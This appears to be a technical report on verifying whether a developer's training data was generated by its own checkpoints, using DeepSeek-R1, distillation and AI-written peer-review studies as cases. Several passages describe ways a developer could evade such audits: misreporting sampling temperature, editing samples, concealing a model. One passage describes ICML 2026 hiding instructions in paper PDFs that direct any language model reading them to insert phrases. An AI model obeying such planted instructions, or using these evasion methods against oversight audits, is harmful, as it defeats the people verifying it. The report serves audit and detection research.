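In the R1-Zero run, the likelihood test should classify the samples as on-policy if the Prover saved the right checkpoints. The software generated 8,192 outputs per round and divided them among 16 updates, so the checkpoint from the start of each round would be the exact source of all that round's outputs. The run had 10,400 steps, so a complete set would contain 650 checkpoints and take up about 870 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. For the final stage, the test needs a correction for the lower temperature.

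The cold-start data is harder to attribute. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek-AI had R1-Zero answer thousands of prompts several times and kept the answers that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a more conversational style. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base, then rewrote others in that style, and people checked the results.

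A test against V3-Base should classify these samples as external. A test against R1-Zero would probably reject them too, because the rewriting changed the wording. For example, R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid first-person pronouns, whereas DeepSeek-R1 more often writes "I". To identify DeepSeek-V3 as the source, the Verifier would need the rewriting instructions and R1-Zero's original answer as context. No model would be the correct candidate source for passages that people rewrote.

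For the second fine-tuning, Dev2 generated several answers to each reasoning prompt, and DeepSeek-AI kept the correct ones. It removed answers with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks in the reasoning. The complete dataset has 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, and about three-quarters concern mathematics or programming. DeepSeek-AI then went back to V3-Base and trained it on this dataset for two or three passes.

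The checkpoint immediately before this stage is therefore V3-Base, but Dev2 generated most of the data. A Verifier who scored the samples only under V3-Base could correctly report that V3-Base did not generate them, yet miss that they came from reinforcement learning earlier in the same project. The Verifier should also score them under every other checkpoint in the transcript.

The Prover's description of the data may not identify the right checkpoint. *DeepSeek-R1* says in its section on distillation that the model DeepSeek-R1 generated the 800,000 samples, but its description of the dataset attributes the reasoning samples to the checkpoint from the first reinforcement learning stage. A Verifier who relied on the first, looser description would test the reasoning samples with the wrong weights and might reject an honest claim about their source.

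### Scoring reinforcement-learned samples under the base model

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether V3-Base would give Dev2's samples unusual scores. The closest evidence comes from smaller models. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. They picked two problems at random from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and had each model write 16 answers per problem. They then measured the perplexity of all the answers under the base model.

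The perplexities of the reinforcement-learned model's answers closely matched the lower part of the range for the base model's answers. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model was already likely to produce such answers, and that reinforcement learning made it produce them more often. This fits their main experiments. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the first attempt, but base models solved more problems when each model had a hundred or more attempts.

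*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) provides broader evidence, using 16 answers to each problem in several test sets. As reinforcement learning continued, the base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers kept falling. The base model's own answers, correct or not, became less probable under the trained model. A Verifier should therefore find it easier to rule out the trained model as the source of the base model's text than to rule out the base model as the source of the trained model's text.

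A one-sided detector that flags unsurprising text would wrongly attribute the reinforcement-learned model's answers to the base model. But the two models may still be distinguishable even if the average surprisal is similar, as in the example of the earlier source that never used token B.

How much the models differ depends on what reinforcement learning changed. If it only removed wrong answers and left the relative probabilities of the correct ones unchanged, it would act as a filter. By the formula for filtered samples, a base model that is right 10 per cent of the time would then differ from the trained model by ln 10, or 2.3 nats, per answer, however long the answers were. The Verifier could hardly ever identify the source of a single answer, but 1,000 answers would provide about 2,300 nats of evidence.

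Real training probably changes more than that. On one set of competition problems, Yue and colleagues found that the model trained with reinforcement learning had an output entropy of 0.22 at temperature 0.6. Raising its temperature to 0.9 increased the entropy to 0.47, roughly matching the base model at temperature 0.6. This is consistent with training having changed many token choices within each answer, in which case longer answers would provide more evidence.

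With samples as long as DeepSeek-AI's, even a tiny difference per token would help identify the model that generated them. A difference of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 5.4 nats over 5,355 tokens, enough to favour that model in about 95 per cent of cases. At 0.02 nats per token, the total would be 107 nats and errors would be extremely rare.

Dev2 may differ from V3-Base much more than the two Qwen models differ from each other. R1-Zero's use of words such as "wait", "however" and "mistake" rose five- to sevenfold during training, and Dev2 also learned the rewritten conversational style. Dev2's samples could therefore be less likely under V3-Base than V3-Base's own output, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found for Qwen.

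### Comparing several candidate authors

If a Verifier has the weights of several models that could have generated a sample, it can compute the sample's total log-likelihood under each model, using the prompt and sampling settings that model would have had. The difference between two models' totals is their log-likelihood ratio. The Neyman–Pearson lemma applies here because the Verifier knows both models' probabilities.

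For DeepSeek-AI's second fine-tuning, the candidates would include V3-Base, R1-Zero, Dev1, Dev2 and DeepSeek-V3. These models share a tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. If candidates use different tokenisers, as Qwen and Llama models do, the Verifier must compare total log-likelihoods for the whole text, because per-token averages would be taken over different tokens.

In the three-token example, suppose the base model produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and reinforcement learning changes these to 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The outside source still uses 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table shows the average total surprisal of 400-token samples in nats, where lower values indicate a better fit.

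| True source of the sample | Scored under the base model | Scored under the reinforcement-learned model | Scored under the outside source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 320.7 | 334.1 | 354.8 |
| Reinforcement-learned model | 256.8 | 245.1 | 326.2 |
| Outside source | 448.7 | 511.9 | 411.9 |

The true source has the lowest total in each row. The base model assigns higher probability to samples from the reinforcement-learned model than to its own samples, as in the experiment by Yue and colleagues. The likelihood ratio still favours the right model by 11.6 nats on average, or about 110,000 to one, and favours the base model in only about 1 in 200 cases.

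The Prover could remove almost all of this evidence by misreporting the temperature. At temperature 0.7, the base model in the example would use the three tokens almost exactly as often as the reinforcement-learned model. If the Prover claimed that the base model had written the samples at that temperature, 400 tokens would provide only about 0.3 nats of evidence against the claim. Real reinforcement learning does more than sharpen probabilities, as the increase in "wait" suggests, so real samples should be easier to attribute. But the Verifier needs to establish the temperature from other evidence, such as committed sampling code, before comparing the models.

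### When the true author is not among the candidates

A likelihood ratio ranks the candidates but can't show that any of them wrote the text. In the last row of the table, a Verifier with only the first two models would find the base model favoured by 63 nats, even though neither model produced the sample. The standardised scores, about +9 under the base model and +16 under the reinforcement-learned one, show that the sample is typical of neither. The Verifier should first choose the best candidate, then check whether the sample is typical of it, and return "none of these" if it is not.

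This check fails if the samples came from an undisclosed model that is very similar to a disclosed one. For example, a Prover could disclose Dev1 and R1-Zero but conceal Dev2. A sample from Dev2 might then fit one of the disclosed models well enough to pass, especially if the sample is short. Testing many samples together would help, but the Verifier would have to account for any filtering of the samples.

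If the Verifier can obtain text from a suspected author but not its weights, it can compare two collections of samples. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test for customers who want to know whether a company is really running the model it advertises. The test has four steps:

1. Collect several answers to each prompt from both the reference model and the service under test.
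2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions where they have the same token.
3. Compare the average count for pairs within each collection with the average for pairs that take one answer from each.
4. Shuffle the answers between the collections many times to see how large a difference would arise by chance.

If the same model wrote both collections, answers from different collections should match about as often as answers from the same collection. This maximum mean discrepancy test doesn't need token probabilities, so researchers can use it with closed models that return only text.

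With 25 prompts, 10 answers per prompt and up to 50 tokens per answer, the test detected changes such as quantisation and watermarking with a median power of 77.4 per cent, at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. Power is the share of real differences that a test detects. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that the output distributions of 11 differed from those of the weights released by Meta.

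Two of their experiments concern related models. In one, they fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 samples with a low learning rate, and the test's power exceeded 50 per cent after only 42 updates. The test also worked when the fine-tuning data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, the test distinguished models from different families with 100 per cent power, but its power fell to about 75 per cent for some pairs of Llama models.

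To apply this method to training data, the Verifier would have a suspected author answer the dataset's prompts. The dataset must contain at least two answers to some prompts, because the test compares answers within each collection. The test therefore suits GRPO, which used 16 outputs per question in DeepSeek-AI's runs, but not a dataset with one answer per question. The Verifier would also have to remove the wrong answers from Dev2's fresh ones before comparing them with the 600,000 correct answers.

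*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the equality test to three unofficial resellers of well-known models, covering eight model configurations. It also used LLMmap, a fingerprinting method that identifies a model from its responses to chosen queries. The two methods broadly agreed. For example, both found signs that one reseller's "GPT-5" was not the official model. The paper warns that a service that passes the equality test may still differ from the official model on other prompts. LLMmap needs a working model that can answer new queries, so it can't identify an undisclosed source model from a finished dataset.

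Sometimes even the developer does not know which training samples a model wrote. DeepSeek-AI says it trained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of the web pages contained many answers by OpenAI's models. It collected these answers unintentionally and could not have declared their source for each page.

### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains a student model with guidance from a teacher model. The student usually trains on text the teacher wrote, as DeepSeek-AI's smaller models did. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher grades each token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) compares this to a chess teacher who comments on each of the student's moves, instead of having the student watch a grandmaster play.

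Each update has four steps:

1. The student generates answers to a set of prompts.
2. The teacher's weights process these answers once, which gives the teacher's probability for each token.
3. The training program computes a grade for each token, equal to the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. It uses these grades in place of task rewards in a standard reinforcement learning update.

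If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the grade is ln 0.05 − ln 0.5, or −2.3. No program checks whether the final answer is correct. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the most common version grades only the sampled tokens. Another version compares the two models' probabilities for the student's k most likely tokens at each position.

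Alibaba's Qwen team used distillation for the smaller models in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), first with text from the teachers and then with text from the students. Thinking Machines reproduces the results for an 8-billion-parameter model:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the teachers' text | 55.0 per cent | Not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6 per cent | 17,920 |
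| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 per cent | 1,800 |

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for models that also process images. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding with GRPO, then combining their abilities in one model through on-policy distillation. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) adapts on-policy distillation to a closed teacher, GPT-5-Chat, whose probabilities were unavailable. The student first trains on the teacher's answers, then on its own answers with guidance from a second model, called a discriminator.

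The likelihood test should classify all the student's samples as on-policy, because the student generated them. The training records would show whether a teacher or a task reward supplied the grades, because basic GRPO gives every token in an answer the same grade, while on-policy distillation grades each token separately. Some runs use both, and LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes software that can combine a teacher's guidance with ordinary rewards.

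As distillation succeeds, the Verifier finds it harder to tell the student from the teacher. The average log-likelihood ratio between them on the student's samples is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the student from the teacher, which the training minimises. In one experiment by Thinking Machines, this divergence fell almost to zero in fewer than 10 steps. After that, the Verifier could hardly tell which model had written a sample, so the first few batches would give the clearest evidence. Thinking Machines notes that developers can also train on partial answers, which would give the Verifier less text per sample.

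### Learned behaviour does not depend on who wrote the samples

Dev3 acquired reasoning behaviour that came from reinforcement learning, although it had no on-policy training itself. The base model scored 15.6 per cent on AIME 2024 before R1-Zero's reinforcement learning began. Dev2 scored 74.0 per cent, and Dev3, made by fine-tuning the base model on Dev2's answers and other data, scored 78.1 per cent.

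Fine-tuning on the same data also improved models from other developers. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.6 per cent after fine-tuning on the 800,000 samples, compared with 47.0 per cent when DeepSeek-AI applied reinforcement learning to a Qwen model of the same size. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on this data solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tried, which they did not find for reinforcement learning. A likelihood test on any of these fine-tuning runs should correctly identify all the samples as external.

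An experiment by Thinking Machines illustrates the converse. The company had Qwen3-32B answer a broad set of chat prompts at temperature 1, then fine-tuned the same model on the answers without selecting or grading them. The model became worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. This result makes sense mathematically, because the average of ∇ log p(x | c) over the model's own samples is zero:

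Σₓ p(x | c) ∇ log p(x | c) = ∇ Σₓ p(x | c) = ∇ 1 = 0

On average, training on ungraded samples therefore doesn't move the weights in any particular direction. Each batch still changes them slightly at random, and Thinking Machines suggests that these changes gradually move the model away from the version that generated the data. The first samples would easily pass the likelihood test, but they carry no information about which answers are better.

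Developers can have ordinary reasons for using such data. In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents and mixed in chat answers that Qwen3-8B had written, to keep the model from forgetting how to follow instructions. When documents made up 70 per cent of the mixture, the model's score on questions about the company rose from 18 to 36 per cent, while its instruction-following score fell from 85 to 79 per cent. With documents alone, the instruction-following score fell to 45 per cent. A Verifier could correctly judge the chat answers to be on-policy, but would be wrong to infer that this run used reinforcement learning.

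Training a model on its own samples is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for it to learn behaviour that came from reinforcement learning. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compares students trained from the same checkpoint with the same GRPO-trained teachers, varying only whether the student or the teacher writes the text. A likelihood test should give opposite results for the two groups, although both learn from teachers trained with reinforcement learning.

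To trace such behaviour, a regulator would need records from outside the run under inspection. For external data, the Prover would have to name the model that generated it and provide that model's training transcript. For on-policy data, the Prover would have to show how it graded the samples and, if a teacher supplied the grades, how the teacher was trained. In a pipeline like DeepSeek-V4's, the reinforcement learning with task rewards happens in the specialists' runs, so a transcript of the final merging stage would not include it.

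## AI-written peer reviews: finding a small or edited share of generated text

A Prover could mix a few on-policy samples into a large set of external data, or edit samples before training on them. Researchers studying peer reviews have faced both problems. Some reviewers have a language model write the whole review, some use one only to correct their grammar, and others use none. Studies of these reviews suggest that a generated share of about 10 per cent is fairly easy to estimate across a large collection, but a share of 1 or 2 per cent can be too small to distinguish from the estimate's error.

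### The mixture model

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated how much text in the reviews for four AI conferences ChatGPT had written or substantially changed. They treat the reviews as a mixture of two sources:

(1 − α) × P + α × Q

P is the distribution of human-written sentences, Q is the distribution of generated ones, and α is the generated share. The method has four steps:

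1. Collect human reviews from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and have GPT-4 write reviews of papers from the same conferences.
2. For each adjective, find the share of human sentences and the share of generated sentences that contain it.
3. Use these shares to calculate the probability of each new sentence under P and under Q, treating the adjectives as independent.
4. Find the α that makes the whole collection of new sentences most probable, by maximising Σ log((1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)).

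Suppose an adjective appears in 1 per cent of human sentences and 10 per cent of generated ones. If it appears in 1.9 per cent of the new sentences, the best estimate of α, the generated share, is 10 per cent, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. The full method combines this evidence across all the adjectives, without classifying individual sentences.

To test it, Liang and colleagues mixed generated reviews with human reviews that predate ChatGPT. The table shows the estimates for three conferences.

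| True generated share | ICLR 2023 | NeurIPS 2022 | CoRL 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 1.6 per cent | 1.8 per cent | 2.4 per cent |
| 2.5 per cent | 4.0 per cent | 4.4 per cent | 4.6 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 10.5 per cent | 11.0 per cent | 10.9 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 23.3 per cent | 24.1 per cent | 23.2 per cent |

For reviews written after ChatGPT's release, the estimates were 6.5 per cent for CoRL 2023, 9.1 per cent for NeurIPS 2023, 10.6 per cent for ICLR 2024 and 16.9 per cent for EMNLP 2023. Reviews for 15 *Nature* journals showed no significant increase. The figures depend on which words are used for the estimate, and the EMNLP figure was 25.5 per cent with nouns instead of adjectives.

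Liang and colleagues also had ChatGPT proofread human reviews without rewriting them. This raised the estimates by only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, so proofreading alone can't explain the results. When a model expanded short outlines into full reviews, the method counted the expanded text as generated. A high estimate could therefore come from reviewers who formed their own opinions and had ChatGPT write them up.

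Counting the sentences that a detector flags worked much worse. In the ICLR 2023 test, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 11.3 per cent of sentences when none were generated and 12.1 per cent when a quarter were. These numbers imply that it flagged about 14.5 per cent of generated sentences, only about 3 percentage points more than for human ones. If the Verifier knows both rates, it can correct the count:

estimated share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

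The denominator is a difference of only about 3 points, so an error of 1 point in the false-alarm rate could change the estimate by roughly 30 points. The sentences were probably too short for Fast-DetectGPT, which works better on whole passages.

### Newer estimates

Most recent studies classify whole reviews and count those flagged. Pangram, which sells an AI-text detector, classified 21 per cent of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. *MELD* (2026) reports that 38.6 per cent of ICLR review summaries in 2025 exceeded a threshold based on earlier reviews. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) sorts pairs of reviews of the same paper by how many of the two were flagged for use of a language model. Its figures imply that the share of reviews flagged rose from about 11 per cent at NeurIPS 2024 to 19 per cent at NeurIPS 2025, and from 36 per cent at ICML 2025 to 52 per cent at ICML 2026.

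These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Liang and colleagues, who estimated a share of sentences. They also depend on how a detector treats partly generated text. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on human reviews from 2017 or earlier and on reviews that models had written or edited. Pangram's detector identified 98.3 per cent of the fully generated reviews and flagged none of the human ones, but it labelled 3.1 per cent of human reviews as AI-written after a model had polished them.

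Saha and colleagues warn that the 21 per cent figure for ICLR 2026 probably includes reviews that people wrote with some help from a model. Polishing can explain only a small part of the figure, because even if reviewers had polished all the other reviews, falsely labelling 3.1 per cent of them would add less than 3 percentage points. Reviews that a model expanded from a reviewer's notes are a bigger source of doubt, because it is unclear whether they should count as AI-written.

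*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied ICML 2026, which applied two policies. One banned language models, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish text. Pangram's detector classified 52.2 per cent of reviews as human-written under the ban and 37.0 per cent under the permissive policy. Among reviewers randomly assigned to a policy, the figures were 48.2 and 35.4 per cent.

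The randomised comparison shows that the ban changed what reviewers did, even if the detector's error rates are uncertain, because the same errors should affect both groups. A Verifier could similarly use data that the same supplier sold to other customers as a control for a suspicious segment. Any difference would still need an explanation, since suppliers may give different customers different material.

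### A small on-policy share

Suppose 1 per cent of a segment is on-policy and the rest comes from an outside supplier. In the earlier three-token example, external samples of 400 tokens had an average standardised score of +9.1. Mixing in 1 per cent of on-policy samples would lower the segment's average to +9.0. The Verifier would have to know the supplier's usual average very precisely to notice so small a change.

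Separate scores make the hidden samples much easier to find. In this example the on-policy samples score near zero, while almost all the external ones score above 5. The Verifier only has to pick enough samples to include at least one on-policy sample, and for *n* random samples the probability of this is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the data is on-policy, a random draw of 300 samples has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one on-policy sample. If only 0.1 per cent were on-policy, the Verifier would need about 3,000 samples for the same chance. The number of samples needed depends on the on-policy share and hardly at all on the size of the dataset.

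Scoring samples individually helps less when on-policy and external text have overlapping scores. In an earlier illustration, the scores of 1,000-token external documents had a mean of zero and a variance of 4.9, and the Verifier would have accepted three-quarters of those documents as on-policy. The Verifier could not then identify a hidden on-policy sample from its score alone, but it could still use a mixture model to estimate the share of on-policy samples. If both score distributions were normal and the Verifier knew them exactly, the standard error of that estimate would be about 1.2 percentage points with 10,000 samples and 0.4 points with 100,000, so noticing a 1 per cent share would take roughly 100,000 samples.

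Larger samples don't remove errors in the assumed distributions. Liang and colleagues estimated shares of 1.6 to 2.4 per cent when the true share was zero, so they could not have distinguished a 1 per cent share from this error. The Verifier has an advantage over them because it can generate as much text as it needs from the checkpoint and measure Q directly, but it still has to estimate P from known external text.

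Dividing the data into groups can make a small share of generated text easier to find. At ICLR 2024, the estimated share was 13.3 per cent among reviewers who posted no replies during the discussion and 3.6 per cent among those who posted at least four. A Verifier could group samples by supplier, subject and type of task. On-policy samples that make up 1 per cent of a dataset might make up 20 per cent of its programming problems.

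### False alarms among the flagged samples

If 1 per cent of the data is on-policy and the false-alarm rate is also 1 per cent, a check of 300 samples will flag about three on-policy samples and about three external ones. Half of the flagged samples are false alarms, even though the test classifies 99 per cent of samples correctly. The table shows how this proportion changes, assuming the test detects 99 per cent of on-policy samples.

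| On-policy share of the data | False alarms among flagged samples, at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate | At a 0.1 per cent rate | At a 0.01 per cent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 8 per cent | 0.9 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 50 per cent | 9 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 91 per cent | 50 per cent | 9 per cent |

The number of flags is also weak evidence in a small check. With no on-policy data, 300 samples would produce three flags on average, and seven or more about 3 per cent of the time. If 1 per cent of the data were on-policy, the Verifier would see seven or more only about 40 per cent of the time. With 3,000 samples, the Verifier would see about 30 flags if none of the data were on-policy and about 60 if 1 per cent were, which is an easy difference to detect.

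This works only if the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent. A rate of 2 per cent would produce 60 flags from external data alone, and the Verifier can't calculate the rate for an unfamiliar source in advance. Saha and colleagues chose thresholds at which Fast-DetectGPT and two other open detectors flagged none of the human reviews in a calibration set, but Fast-DetectGPT flagged 0.2 per cent of human reviews in the main test. NeurIPS 2025 had more than 75,000 reviews, so even a rate of 0.1 per cent could lead to 75 wrongful accusations.

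### The dispute over whether detection is possible

In 2023, two groups of researchers reached apparently opposite conclusions about detecting AI-written text. Both based their arguments on the total variation distance between human and generated text. For any set of possible texts, each source has some probability of producing a text in the set, and the distance is the largest difference between these two probabilities over all sets. It is 0 for identical sources and 1 for sources that never produce the same text.

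Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for a distance TV, every detector satisfies

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and generated text is 0.1, the best possible AUROC is at most 0.595, barely better than guessing. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) expresses the same limit as an error rate. When human and generated texts are equally common, the best detector is wrong with probability ½(1 − TV), which is 45 per cent here. Sadasivan and colleagues concluded that detection becomes unreliable as models get better at imitating people.

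Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept this bound for one text but consider a detector that receives several texts from the same source, such as the posts of one social media account. Let δ be the distance for a single text. They show that the distance between two collections of *n* independent texts is at least

1 − 2e^(−nδ²/2)

This approaches 1 as *n* grows, however small δ is. From it they derive the number of texts needed to reach an AUROC of ε:

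n ≥ (1/δ²) × ln(2/(1 − ε))

For δ = 0.1 and an AUROC of 0.99, the formula gives about 530 texts. It assumes that the best detector reaches the upper bound of Sadasivan and colleagues exactly, which happens only in special cases. Without this assumption, the same proof guarantees an AUROC of 0.99 with about 920 texts.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on news and Wikipedia passages, where giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores were normally distributed, a second independent passage should raise the AUROC only to about 0.81, so part of the gain may have come from how they built the pairs.

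The two results are compatible because one limits what a detector can infer from a single text, and the other describes what it can infer from many. In the three-token example, the distance between the checkpoint and the outside source is 0.2 for one token, which limits the AUROC to 0.68, yet a detector can identify the source of a 400-token sample almost perfectly.

Extra text doesn't always help this much. *Who Wrote This?* points out that extra text can't make the best detector worse, but that the detector's error need not fall to zero. The memorised software licence in the earlier example adds almost nothing, however long it is. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent texts, which increases the number of texts required.

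The more serious problem for the Verifier is that a mixed segment has more than one source. If a share *s* of the samples is on-policy, the distance between the segment's distribution and that of purely external data is only *s* × δ. With δ = 0.1 and a 1 per cent share, the number of samples the formula requires rises from 530 to 5.3 million. This is a cautious figure that covers the hardest cases. When on-policy samples are unmistakable, 300 may be enough, as in the earlier calculation.

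Both bounds also assume that the detector knows the two distributions. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) objects to this assumption for essays, because a teacher can sample from a model but doesn't know how a particular student writes. Similarly, the Verifier knows the checkpoint's distribution but not the supplier's. With enough samples, it will detect even a tiny departure from its assumptions about external text, but the cause might be an unusual supplier rather than generated text.

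### Edited samples

Once someone edits a sample, the checkpoint's probabilities no longer describe how the whole text was produced. The proof that on-policy scores average zero then fails, so the Verifier loses its exact guarantee on the miss rate. How much power the test loses depends on the amount and kind of editing.

Suppose an editor takes a 400-token sample from the three-token example and replaces some of its tokens with tokens from the outside source. If the Verifier accepts scores between −2.58 and 2.58, the miss rate rises from 1 per cent with no edits to about 5 per cent when a tenth of the tokens are replaced, 23 per cent when a fifth are, and 56 per cent when three-tenths are. In real text, an edit can also make the following words harder to predict.

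A likelihood ratio against a known outside source works better on edited samples, because the unedited tokens still provide evidence. In the example, the ratio favours the checkpoint by about 34 nats on average for an unedited sample, and by about 20 nats after the editor replaces a fifth of the tokens. The standardised score does worse because it tests whether the entire sample is typical of the checkpoint.

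The Verifier could also estimate the generated share within a single sample. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) applies the mixture model of Liang and colleagues to individual reviews and papers, and classifies a text as model-assisted if the estimated share is above 15 per cent. A single review has far fewer sentences than a whole conference's reviews, so its estimate must be much less precise. The method would therefore suit long rollouts better than short ones.

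A developer can also have the checkpoint polish text that people wrote. In the tests by Saha and colleagues, Fast-DetectGPT caught 70 per cent of fully generated reviews and flagged 4.6 per cent of those that people wrote and a model polished. Including the reviewed paper in the context raised both the detection rate and the false alarms of the open detectors. This is consistent with the earlier caution that Taguchi and colleagues' figures overstate the benefit of having the prompt.

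When a model polishes a person's text, the person supplies the content and the model chooses some of the words. The checkpoint's probabilities can't establish where each idea came from, so a regulator would have to decide how to classify such text. *Twice-Told Critiques* describes the opposite case, in which a reviewer puts a language model's criticisms in their own words. A text detector can't recognise this use.

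### What editing costs the Prover

Editing weakens the reasons for generating on-policy data. Importance ratios become unreliable because nobody can calculate exactly how likely a human editor was to choose each token. If the training software uses the checkpoint's probability instead, it treats the editor's words as the model's own choices. A high reward then trains the model to imitate the editor as well as to repeat its own successful reasoning.

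Editing a sample may also make its reward incorrect. Changing one character in a program can make it fail its tests, so the Prover would have to score the sample again. In a strictly on-policy run, editing and rescoring each batch must finish before the next update. INTELLECT-2 used 4,096 rollouts per round, too many for people to edit by hand without long delays, and using a second model to edit them would take additional compute.

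Editing samples probably reduces their training value less in filtered self-training, which doesn't require importance ratios. To make some of R1-Zero's answers more useful, DeepSeek-AI rewrote them before fine-tuning on them. Nobody seems to have measured how training value falls as the amount of editing rises. This matters because light editing leaves most of the likelihood evidence intact, so editing would be a practical way to evade the test only if samples kept their value after heavy editing.

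### Evidence beyond the text

The Verifier can combine the likelihood test with evidence that doesn't depend on wording. For example, the organisers of ICML 2026 hid instructions in the PDFs of papers under the ban, telling any language model that processed the file to include two phrases in its output. They chose the phrases at random from a list of about 170,000. Kim and colleagues report that the probability of even one false match among roughly 53,000 reviews was about 1 in 10,000.

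The organisers could calculate this rate without knowing how reviewers write, because they chose the phrases themselves. But the check caught only some kinds of use. It flagged about 1.5 per cent of reviews under the ban, while 22.5 per cent of the reviewers under the ban who answered an anonymous survey admitted using a language model. Confidential interviews with a developer's staff might similarly reveal practices that a technical check misses.

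The most direct evidence about training data is a record of how the developer obtained each sample. An honest Prover who bought examples should have a contract, invoices and delivery dates, and the supplier should have its own copy of the files. The Verifier can ask the supplier to confirm the hashes of a few randomly chosen samples. Records that only the Prover holds are weaker evidence because the Prover could have written them later.

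Even imperfect records can resolve much of the doubt about a flagged sample. Suppose half of the flagged samples are false alarms, and suppliers fail to confirm 5 per cent of genuine external samples but 90 per cent of hidden on-policy ones. If a supplier can't confirm a flagged sample, the odds that it is on-policy rise from even to 18 to 1, a probability of about 95 per cent. This assumes that external samples that raise false alarms are no more likely to lack records than other external samples.

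The Verifier could also check records of inference, the computation used to generate text. INTELLECT-2 used about 4.5 times as much compute to generate rollouts as to train on them. At that ratio, generating 1 per cent of a dataset would take about 4.5 per cent as much compute as training on all of it, or 72 per cent if the Prover kept only one output in 16. The smaller amount might not stand out at a company that serves many customers, so the Verifier would need records that link each large block of inference to a customer or an internal project.
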